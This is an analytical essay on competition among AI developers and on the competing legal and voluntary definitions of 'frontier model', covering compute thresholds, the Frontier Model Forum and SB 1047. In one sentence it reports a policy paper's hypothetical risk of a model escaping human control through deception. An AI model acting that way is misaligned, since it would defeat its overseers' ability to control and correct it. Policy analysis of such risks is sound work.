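They predicted that a few firms would control enough of these assets to dominate the market, and that newcomers would mostly build applications on those firms' models, as app developers do on smartphones. They suggested that the best hope for wider competition was a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to weaken its rivals, and they had Meta in mind. By their count, close to 30% of the language models that startups and academic groups had introduced by the end of 2023 descended from Meta's Llama, which other developers quickly built on after its parameters leaked that March.

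The market did become concentrated at the top, but two startups held the first two places in December 2026, and another startup, Moonshot, had the best open-weight model. Azoulay and colleagues could answer that OpenAI and Anthropic were already leaders in 2024, and that they meant to predict how later entrants would do. That answer is reasonable for OpenAI and Anthropic but not for Moonshot, which released nothing close to the frontier until after they wrote.

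Teece's distinction between specialised and generic complementary assets may explain why the startups did better than EMI. A specialised asset, like a repair network for one unusual engine, has a narrow use, while a generic one serves many purposes. A data centre full of AI chips is closer to generic, because it can train anybody's model. Several cloud companies also compete to rent theirs out. Teece argued that an innovator can safely rely on contracts when its invention is hard to copy and several suppliers have enough capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic met the first condition by keeping their parameters secret. The second fails when chips run short, and the owners of the chips can then once again decide who gets to compete.

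### Why an incumbent might outbid a newcomer

A firm's existing profits can weaken its reason to invent, which is known as the replacement effect. This effect depends on those profits being safe if the firm does nothing. In 1982, Gilbert and Newbery instead assumed that a rival would take the new product if the incumbent didn't.

Suppose a monopoly on the new product is worth 150. If a rival gets the product, the rival earns 60 and the incumbent, competing against it, earns 40. The incumbent would pay up to 150 − 40 = 110 to keep the product for itself, while the rival would pay at most 60. The incumbent can outbid the rival because competition lowers total profit from 150 to 100. If the new product made the old one worthless, a rival that got it would earn the whole 150 and the incumbent would earn nothing. Each would then pay up to 150, so the incumbent would have no advantage.

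Reinganum objected that spending more does not guarantee success. Gilbert, in *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?*, lists other assumptions that the result needs: the patent must block every other way into the market, the incumbent must have no existing competitors, and the rival must be unable to sell the incumbent exclusive rights. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that the last assumption matters because, if firms can sell patents, the better inventor wins the race and the two firms then strike a deal. In the example, the rival would accept anything above 60 for its patent, and the incumbent would pay anything below 110. The market would still end up with one seller, but the newcomer would have made the invention.

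Salant's version looks more like AI, where large firms have repeatedly bought what smaller ones built. But no patent keeps new firms out of the AI market. Google's purchase of DeepMind did not stop others from founding OpenAI less than two years later, and an incumbent that wanted to keep its monopoly would have had to keep buying every serious challenger. There are also several incumbents, and one can gain by funding a challenger to another, as Microsoft did with OpenAI.

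### Purchases, investments and cloud contracts

Google bought DeepMind, but after 2019 cloud companies usually took stakes in startups instead and sold them computing time. In January 2025, staff at the FTC, the American competition regulator, put the total investment in three of these partnerships at more than $20 billion. Thurrott's *FTC Warns on Big Tech Partnerships with AI Startups* gives the sum for each, and Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* reports a later investment in Anthropic.

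| Date | Deal | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | Press reports ranged from $400 million to $650 million |
| From July 2019 | Microsoft invests in OpenAI | $13.75 billion by January 2025 |
| From 2023 | Amazon invests in Anthropic | $8 billion by January 2025 |
| From 2023 | Google invests in Anthropic | $2.55 billion by January 2025 |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia announce investments in Anthropic | $15 billion |
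| February 2026 | SpaceX absorbs xAI | Exchange of shares that reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion |

The last deal differs from the others because Elon Musk already controlled both companies. SpaceX was an established firm, but in rockets and satellites rather than AI.

FTC staff found that, besides shares, the cloud companies' contracts gave them rights to part of the startups' revenue, rights to be consulted, and some rights of control and exclusivity. heise online's *Microsoft, Google* also reports a concern that the deals obliged OpenAI and Anthropic to spend heavily, which in practice meant buying their partners' cloud services. Some of each investment therefore came back to the investor as sales. According to the FTC, the partners could also see sensitive technical and business information that others could not, and all three were building their own competing models.

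Owning a stake in the rival also changes the bidding in the earlier example. If the incumbent owned a quarter of the rival, it would collect 15 of the rival's 60 and lose less by letting the rival win. The most it would pay to keep the product for itself would therefore fall from 110 to 95. This may be one reason Google could fund Anthropic while competing with it. Google profits if Anthropic wins, even though it would rather win with its own models.

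### Google's recovery

Google is the best example of an established firm whose assets eventually gave it an advantage. It designs its own AI chips, pays for its research with advertising profits, and can offer a new model to its search users on the day of release. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in Arena's ranking of user preferences in March 2025. Gemini 3 followed in November, and Quartz (2025) reported that its reviews were so good that OpenAI's Sam Altman warned staff to expect "rough vibes". Analysts told Quartz that the connection with search gave Google distribution that OpenAI could not match.

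Quartz nevertheless expected Google's advantage to be temporary, and in 2026 Google lost the lead, regained it and lost it again. It is now one of three companies that alternate in the lead. Google has the fullest set of complementary assets, so if such assets gave their owner an advantage that kept growing, it should be well ahead by now.

Incumbents' assets may be necessary for reaching the frontier, but Amazon's example shows that they are not sufficient. The company has the largest cloud business, its own chips and a large stake in Anthropic, yet none of its own models was among the top five on the Artificial Analysis index on 27 October 2026.

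### The startups founded since 2023

Many researchers have since left the leading laboratories to try what OpenAI and Anthropic did. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Yann LeCun left Meta to work on "world models", which learn to predict how an environment changes rather than which word comes next. Radical Ventures, an investment firm with stakes in several such companies, counted more than 40 in 2026, with about $40 billion in combined funding. More than 40 of the founders came from DeepMind.

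By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together had raised only $5.3 billion by the time ChatGPT came out. The newcomers have far more money than their predecessors had at the same age, but they also have further to catch up, since the leading laboratories have now raised nearly $400 billion. A typical newcomer spends well over half its budget on computing. Radical Ventures considers a guaranteed multi-year supply of computing scarcer than capital, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, has invested in more of these companies than any other firm. Azoulay and colleagues would have expected all of this.

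None of the newcomers had a model at the top of the main rankings by December 2026. Safe Superintelligence reached a valuation of $32 billion within a year of its founding without publishing a product plan. Thinking Machines' first product, in October 2025, was a service for adapting other companies' open models. It's too early to call the group a failure, because OpenAI needed more than four years to reach GPT-3 and some of the newcomers are avoiding the leaders' methods. But DeepSeek released R1 less than two years after its founding.

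Investors disagree about which AI companies have an incumbent's advantage. At an event reported by The Information, Gavin Baker of Atreides Management argued that Google and xAI, which was founded in 2023, would be hard to catch because they already had good models, large numbers of users and supercomputers. Karin Fronczke of Fidelity thought OpenAI, which was founded in 2015 and has Fidelity as an investor, had the same advantage.

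Larger companies have already absorbed some AI startups, including three co-founded by people who wrote the transformer paper. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI that brought Noam Shazeer back, and Amazon hired much of Adept's staff. Nvidia took on Ashish Vaswani and the Essential AI team in 2026. Axios had expected the giants to bring former employees' ideas back in-house in this way.

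### Inventing, scaling up and releasing

The two accounts disagree partly because "originate" can mean different things. Established firms have the better claim to have invented the techniques behind frontier models. Google produced the transformer and, at least until 2023, more of the widely adopted techniques than anyone else. OpenAI contributed some important ones, including the use of human ratings to train models to follow instructions, and universities supplied others, such as the attention mechanism. Nobody can reliably make the same comparison for later years, because the leading developers now publish much less about their methods.

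Both startups and established firms helped scale up language models. OpenAI was the first to bet heavily on making them larger, and it released GPT-2 five months before Microsoft first invested in the company. But it soon needed an established firm's computers, and it trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided. Google's PaLM then used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3 and held the record for training compute in 2022, until GPT-4 passed it.

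Startups have led most clearly in releasing new kinds of model to the public. OpenAI did so with ChatGPT and o1, and the incumbents followed. The replacement effect should also matter most at release, because a finished model threatens a company's existing business only once customers can use it.

### Is a startup with an incumbent's money still an entrant?

OpenAI and Anthropic remained legally separate companies that chose their own research and competed with their investors. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 showed the extent and limits of that independence. The board dismissed Altman with almost no warning to Microsoft, which had no board seat. But Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to join them, and Altman was back within five days. Anthropic depends on a wider group of backers, including Amazon,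 Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so it would be less exposed if one of them withdrew.

Few companies have reached the frontier without a rival's money and computing hardware. DeepSeek came close to the lead but did not take it. xAI is the strongest example of an independent entrant, although its founder was the richest person in the world. It built its own data centre in Memphis, and its Grok 4 model briefly topped the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, seven months before SpaceX absorbed the company.

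## Frontier as a place relative to other models

The rankings that put Anthropic or Google ahead in a given month can also define the category. By this definition, a frontier model is any model at or near the best of its time, no matter who built it or how much compute its training took. In May 2026, Third Way used this definition to name seven models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark, xAI's Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. Five had come out the month before. By December, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released stronger ones.

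People who prefer a moving line mostly argue that the newest models are the least understood. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to have outside auditors examine the most capable systems. It defines the frontier by capability because what a system can do bears more directly on its risks than the compute or money that went into it. A moving line also tends to keep the group small. Third Way cites a projection that 239 models will have used more than 10^26 operations by 2030, up from a handful in 2025, and "frontier" would be an odd name for a group that large.

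### How close to the best

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, made voluntary promises to the American government about testing and securing their models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applies the promises about particular models only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists the models a new one had to surpass: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. GPT-4 was the strongest language model listed, so including the weaker ones did not change the threshold for language models. Their developers had all signed, which may be why the list includes them.

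GPT-4 itself therefore fell outside the promises. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that they also excluded any later model that only equalled GPT-4 and, apparently, narrower systems. The meaning of "current" is also unclear. If it refers to the day the companies signed, GPT-4 is a fixed threshold that dozens of models have since passed, but if it refers to the day of each release, only a model that surpasses all earlier ones counts.

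More companies signed that September, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia. Most had little prospect of beating GPT-4 soon, so the July wording would have committed them to almost nothing about their own models. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead compares a new model with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Even a company far behind the leaders therefore took on duties whenever its new model surpassed its own previous best.

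The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley meeting, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a model that only equals the best still counts. Officials wrote that they had built on definitions already used by companies and civil-society groups, and that they were still working out where the frontier lay. The government's discussion paper gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. Bard's model was weaker than GPT-4, so officials must have read "match" loosely. The summit's scope also included a few narrow systems with dangerous abilities, because nobody could be sure that the riskiest systems would be general. The Seoul commitments of 2024 kept the comparison with the most advanced models but referred to "models or systems", as Rijo notes.

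The Frontier Model Forum has loosened its definition of a frontier model since its founding. In the joint announcement of July 2023, OpenAI and the other founders defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this would have excluded any company whose models did not surpass all existing ones, including some of the founders. For membership purposes, the Forum now requires a general-purpose model to outperform "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities, so a model with mediocre general performance might qualify if it were unusually good at virology.

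Brundage and colleagues define the frontier to include models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of general benchmarks. They consider this similar to the Forum's test. The main difference, they say, is that theirs covers whole systems, meaning a model plus the software and tools around it. This affects some widely used products, such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Cowork, which Third Way classes as agentic systems rather than frontier models.

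The two tests also treat restricted models differently. The Forum's twelve months start only when a model is widely deployed, so a model offered only to a few selected customers is never used for comparison. The "state-of-the-art" test doesn't require wide deployment. This difference would hardly have mattered in 2023, but by spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their latest models because the models were skilled at cyberattacks.

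### The tests applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November 2026, scored 31 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on Raschka's scale on 3 December. But it scored higher than any model that was publicly available before about 1 September.

| Definition | What the model must beat or match | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Beat every released model | Not frontier if "current" means the day of the test; frontier if it means July 2023 |
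| White House, September 2023 | Beat its own developer's previous best | Frontier, because it beat Kimi K3 |
| UK government, 2023 | Match today's most advanced models | Not frontier, unless "match" is loose enough to cover a gap of 31 points |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Beat the most advanced existing models | Not frontier |
| Frontier Model Forum, current | Beat every other model widely deployed for a year | Frontier |
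| Brundage and colleagues, 2026 | Be no more than a year behind the best | Frontier, at about three months behind |

The last two answers don't depend much on the choice of benchmark. Even if Kimi K3.1 Pro's real lag were twice as long as its scores suggest, the lag would still be well under a year, so Kimi is a frontier model by Brundage and colleagues' definition. But only part of their auditing scheme would apply to it. They designed the scheme for closed-weight models, because both the auditor's access and the developer's safeguards work differently once anyone can download the parameters.

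### Who supplies the yardstick

Every relative test compares models with existing products, most of which belong to the developers that already lead the market. Whether this helps those developers depends on what the label brings. If it brings duties, a strict test exempts products already on sale and any new ones that only match them, which helps both leaders and followers. But if the label qualifies a developer to join an organisation, the same test keeps followers out.

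To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must prove that it has the expertise and resources "to develop or deploy at scale frontier AI models", according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. Finally, it must support outside evaluations and independent research, and commit to at least three years of financial support.

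These conditions have sensible purposes, since a safety body has little use for members with no safety work to share, but they are harder for a new company to meet. A startup with one excellent model may have no record of reviewing earlier ones, and a founder who thinks talk of catastrophe is overblown would still have to acknowledge the risks in public. Money is probably a smaller obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $3 million for 2025, which averages half a million dollars per member, far less than the cost of training a leading model.

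The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The announcements listed in its *Publications* show no new member since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. An executive from each of the six sits on the Forum's board, so a new developer has to apply to an organisation run by its competitors.

xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot are all absent. Third Way named models from the first three among its seven in May 2026 and named none from Amazon or Microsoft. The word "or" in the Forum's rule helps to explain the mismatch. In 2023 a member had to "develop *and* deploy" frontier models. A cloud company that runs other developers' models for thousands of customers can now argue that it qualifies by deployment alone, although Amazon and Microsoft also train models of their own.

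These four companies may never have applied to the Forum, so their absence doesn't prove that it turned them away. The safety conditions would probably be an obstacle for the Chinese developers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before release. They also described Meta, Mistral and xAI as less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic in working with outside assessors. Yet Meta is a member, so the Forum can't be applying this condition very strictly.

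Membership has practical value. In March 2025 the six companies agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copy their models through distillation, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. They have a security reason to do so, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards, and a commercial one, because US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of such copying, so DeepSeek seems unlikely to join.

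### Problems with a moving line

Applying a relative definition requires a way to rank models, and rankings disagree. In late November 2026, for example, Arena and Artificial Analysis ranked Google and Anthropic differently. If only the best model counts as frontier, which company gets the label depends on the ranking used. Including every developer within a year of the best model makes such disagreements matter less for the leaders, but they still matter at the bottom of the group, where a developer can be eleven months behind on one set of tests and thirteen on another.

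Scores at release can also understate what a model can do. The UK government's discussion paper observed that users often find abilities that developers missed before release, and that better prompts, tools and surrounding software can cheaply improve a finished model. A model might therefore qualify as frontier months after release because someone outside the company found a better way to use it.

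More often, a model will lose the label with age. Kimi K3.1 Pro only equalled the score of Claude Fable 5.1. If Claude Fable 5.1 remains widely available, it will become one of the models used for comparison under the Forum's definition in September 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro will then no longer outperform every model that has been deployed for a year, so it will stop being a frontier model ten months after its release, even though downloaded copies will work as well as before.

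One argument for defining the frontier relative to other models is that by the time a model drops out of the category, researchers will have studied it and defenders will have had time to prepare for what it can do. This is a fair reason to move scarce auditors to newer models, but a much weaker reason to end a legal duty such as guarding the parameters against theft, because the older model would be just as useful to a thief.

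The number of models in the group also depends on the pace of progress. Brundage and colleagues warn that if general capability scores stopped rising quickly, very few systems would be in scope, and that fast progress would have the opposite effect. The Forum's definition is more sensitive to a slowdown. If the best score stood still for a year, no new model could qualify without setting a record, whereas one that tied with the leader would still be frontier under the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*. That second definition could miss a system trained for one dangerous purpose, because such a system may do badly on general benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for particular kinds of risk.

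A developer also can't be sure before training whether its model will qualify. The British discussion paper explains that more compute and data improve average performance fairly predictably, but that nobody can reliably predict which new abilities a larger model will gain. Under the White House's July wording or the British one, whether the model qualifies also depends on what rivals release, which the developer can't be sure of either.

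The Forum's twelve-month rule removes most of the uncertainty about rivals. Suppose a company starts training in January and plans to release the model in September. The models that will have been widely deployed for a year by then were already on the market the previous September, so the company can test every model it has to beat before it buys any computing time. It still doesn't know how well its own model will do.

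### A federal body to move the line

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, August 2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to write a definition based on the capabilities that matter for the risks in question. CAISI would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly. Maldonado argues that a fixed line burdens developers of fairly harmless models and misses dangerous ones made cheaply by distillation. A moving definition has a precedent in EU law, which already compares models with the most advanced ones.

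Having CAISI set the threshold would solve some of these problems. It could choose one set of tests, which would settle which ranking counts for legal purposes even if engineers still disagreed. It could also update the threshold on dates announced in advance, so that a company's duties didn't change whenever a rival released a model. But a developer would still have to train a model to find out what it can do. CAISI would also need access to unreleased models, which it now tests only by agreement with their developers.

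The Center for Data Innovation also wants to keep the category limited to a relatively small number of models and to base membership on dangerous capabilities, but these aims may conflict. Suppose that in 2027 only five models can seriously help someone build a biological weapon, and that by 2029 a hundred can. To keep the category small, CAISI would have to drop models that are as dangerous as they were in 2027. If it kept them all, the definition would no longer describe a frontier. Maldonado does not say which aim should take priority, but laws meant to prevent mass casualties should presumably put the danger first.

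Third Way also wants a federal definition that officials can update with CAISI's advice, but accepts training compute as a stand-in for now. Brundage and colleagues concede that such stand-ins are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, and ask only that any threshold in the rules be open to revision.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If the body begins work before Congress acts, the companies that CAISI is supposed to classify may write a definition first.

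## Frontier as danger, measured by training compute

A model's rank doesn't determine whether it is dangerous, so *Frontier AI Regulation* made danger part of the definition of a frontier model. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and 23 co-authors published the paper in July 2023. Several worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and others came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. According to a note beside the names, neither the people listed nor their employers necessarily endorse every claim.

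The paper defines frontier models as powerful foundation models that "could" be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Its examples are helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and escaping human control through deception. The definition excludes narrow programs, even very dangerous ones. Researchers had already used a drug-discovery program to generate more than 40,000 toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws suited such programs better.

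"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) defined frontier models as those that "could" have dangerous capabilities, because many of the precautions it recommended, such as a risk assessment before training, come before anyone knows what a model can do. According to the paper, no model then in use was dangerous enough to qualify, but regulators should assume that the next generation might be. The definition therefore mainly described models that nobody had released yet.

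Anderljung and colleagues admitted that this was too vague for a law, and in an appendix they looked for a better definition. They wanted one that caught only models with a real chance of being dangerous and that a developer could apply before training. Meeting both conditions was hard because nobody had a rigorous way to tell in advance which models would be dangerous.

One option was for an expert regulator to keep a list of dangerous abilities. The list might be too rigid, or it might grow until it burdened harmless models, and developers still couldn't use it to determine which training runs were covered. Another option was to regulate only models likely to surpass the most capable model that tests had shown to be safe. But a new model trained with less data and compute can still be more capable because of a better algorithm. The simplest option was a training compute threshold, such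 as 10^26 FLOP. The appendix concludes that none of its approaches "seem fully satisfying".

### Why lawmakers chose compute anyway

Lawmakers care about risk, but risk is even harder to measure than capability, which developers can mostly measure only after training. Developers know the amount of compute earlier, because they plan it carefully before spending the money. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Either proxy can fail, since a developer can waste compute on a poor model, and a very capable model may be of little use to a terrorist.

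Anderljung and colleagues pointed out another practical advantage of compute, which is that anyone who can afford an enormous training run can probably afford to comply with the rules. They estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost around $100 million or more. They also suggested exempting developers below that figure, so that small companies and universities could be certain the rules did not apply to them.

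The 10^26 FLOP threshold was attractive in 2023 because the most capable models had been trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so any model above it would be new to everyone. No experiment had shown that models become dangerous at that level. *Legal Considerations* compares this approach with American chemicals law, which treats any substance missing from an official list as "new" and restricts its manufacture, whether or not anyone has shown it to be harmful.

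A common formula gives a rough estimate of a model's training compute:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) that trains on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13) therefore needs

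6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is more than three times the European threshold of 10^25 but about a third of the American one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is roughly this size, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25. A developer would have to train the model in the example on about 42 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold without adding parameters.

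Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only that fraction. The formula also leaves out the compute used to generate practice answers during reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

### Four legal tests

| Rule | Compute test | What else counts |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 if the training data are mainly biological sequences | Nothing, for the reporting duties |
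| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 creates a presumption | Capability compared with the most advanced models; the Commission can also designate a smaller model |
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | More than 10^26 | *Or* performance likely to match that of a 10^26 model from 2024 |
| SB 1047, final version | More than 10^26 until 2027, then a figure set by a state agency | *And* a training cost above $100 million |

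President Biden's order contained two definitions. The broad one resembled Anderljung's. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed very well, or could be easily modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health, even if it had safeguards against misuse. Applying that definition required judgement, so until the Department of Commerce wrote detailed conditions, the order used a second definition, based on compute, to determine which companies had to report to the government. The compute threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which suggests that the drafters knew compute alone was a poor guide to danger.

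The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, but the developer can dispute this. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can submit arguments against the classification at the same time, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. It can try to show that its model is inferior to the most advanced ones, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Someone releasing a model like Llama 3.1 405B in December 2026 would have a good case, because the model would be far behind the most advanced ones despite being well over the threshold.

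The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, based on seven criteria that include parameters, data, test results and number of users. It can change the threshold as algorithms and chips improve. The European test thus combines a fixed number with a comparison between models. It therefore shares a weakness of relative definitions, which is that a model can drop out of the category because others have improved.

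### How SB 1047 changed direction

The California Senate passed a version of SB 1047 in May 2024 that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered smaller models if their developers could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The drafters expected better algorithms to reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and the second clause would have covered the resulting models. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly removed that clause and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

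The change had no short-term effect, because training a model with 10^26 FLOP already cost more than $100 million. But the May version covered any model that met either the compute threshold or the capability test, whereas the final version covered only models that met both the compute and cost thresholds. The final version could therefore exclude a model above the compute threshold, which the May version could not.

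Suppose that 10^26 FLOP cost exactly $100 million in 2024 and that the price halves every two years. By 2028 the same compute costs $25 million, so a model must use more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP to pass the cost test, four times the original threshold. If better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a quarter, the May version would cover a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The two versions' thresholds, equal in 2024, would then differ by a factor of 16.

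Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the bill's text fixed the cost threshold at $100 million. The agency therefore could not have extended the bill to a dangerous model that cost $10 million to train from scratch, however low it set the compute threshold. The final version did cover some cheaper work on existing models. Further training of a covered model would have created another covered model if it cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

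The May wording would have required someone to decide each year how much compute matched 10^26 in 2024. *Legal Considerations* examines what would happen if Congress copied this wording. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, federal courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Unless Congress expressly let an agency set the yearly figure, a company that challenged the figure would have a better chance of winning than before the decision.

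### How many models cross the lines

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to have passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. President Trump had revoked Biden's order the month before, so no publicly released model is known to have crossed the order's main threshold while the order was in force, though companies may have reported training runs that were still under way.

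Two groups then forecast how many more would follow.

| Forecast | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | — | About 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 (90% interval: 103 to 306) | 81 (90% interval: 45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, by 2030 | — | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assumed that the total compute used for AI worldwide would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, about 90% of training compute went to models at least a tenth the size of the largest.

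Epoch AI first projected that the computing used in the largest training run would grow about 4.6-fold a year, based on forecasts of hardware spending, computing per dollar and training time. It then estimated how many notable models would be released each year and assumed that their computing, relative to the largest model's, would be distributed as in the past. In its low scenario, spending levels off and only three models a year come close to the record. Its high scenario has more than 50 such models in 2030 and a trillion-dollar computing cluster.

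Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. They also don't predict exactly how many models any law will cover. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 was developed from V3, but some laws might count them separately. Kumar and Manning note that European rules would not cover a model offered only in China.

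The best actual count covers only the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and stops around mid-2025. Epoch AI found 33 models at or above that threshold, plus 22 that might have crossed it. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI called the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Laws use compute as a proxy for capability, but where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often had to estimate compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

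The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, according to the provision as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some much less. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, added that these included models that had advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. If other developers now need equally little compute, Epoch AI's forecast of 30 models above that level by January 2027 is probably too high.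 But McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter in the same discussion pointed out that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, may have used more than 10^26 operations. Even so, at least some models that were among the best in the world when they came out are not "frontier models" under California law.

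### Reasoning models

Reasoning models weaken the link between compute and capability, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies set their own limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of that stage. Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the figures that Kaplan compared for four OpenAI models. Lower loss is better, and the capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index by Epoch AI.

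| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but the two reasoning models, o1 and o3, were more capable overall. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but 3.7 scored ten points higher.

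A compute threshold can count the compute used for reinforcement learning, so it should work better than a limit on loss. How much better depends on how much compute reinforcement learning uses. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10^25, but it could not estimate the figures for o1 or o3. If o1 started from a base like GPT-4o, as its loss suggests, it outperformed GPT-4.5 with less compute unless reinforcement learning added more than about 70% to the base model's training compute. Reinforcement learning probably added much less than that in 2024.

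Reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer. A user who lets a model work for an hour instead of a minute may get a much better result, but definitions based on training compute don't count the computing done in that hour. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that thresholds written in 2023 relied on a relationship between training compute and capability that was about to change, though it doesn't prove that these methods caused the acceleration.

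### Distillation and better algorithms

With distillation, another developer may have done most of the computation. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and another company uses its answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The first model is above both the American and European thresholds and the second is below both, even if it has learned much of what made the first one dangerous. Distilled models are usually weaker than their originals, but a weaker model may still be able to help with a cyberattack.

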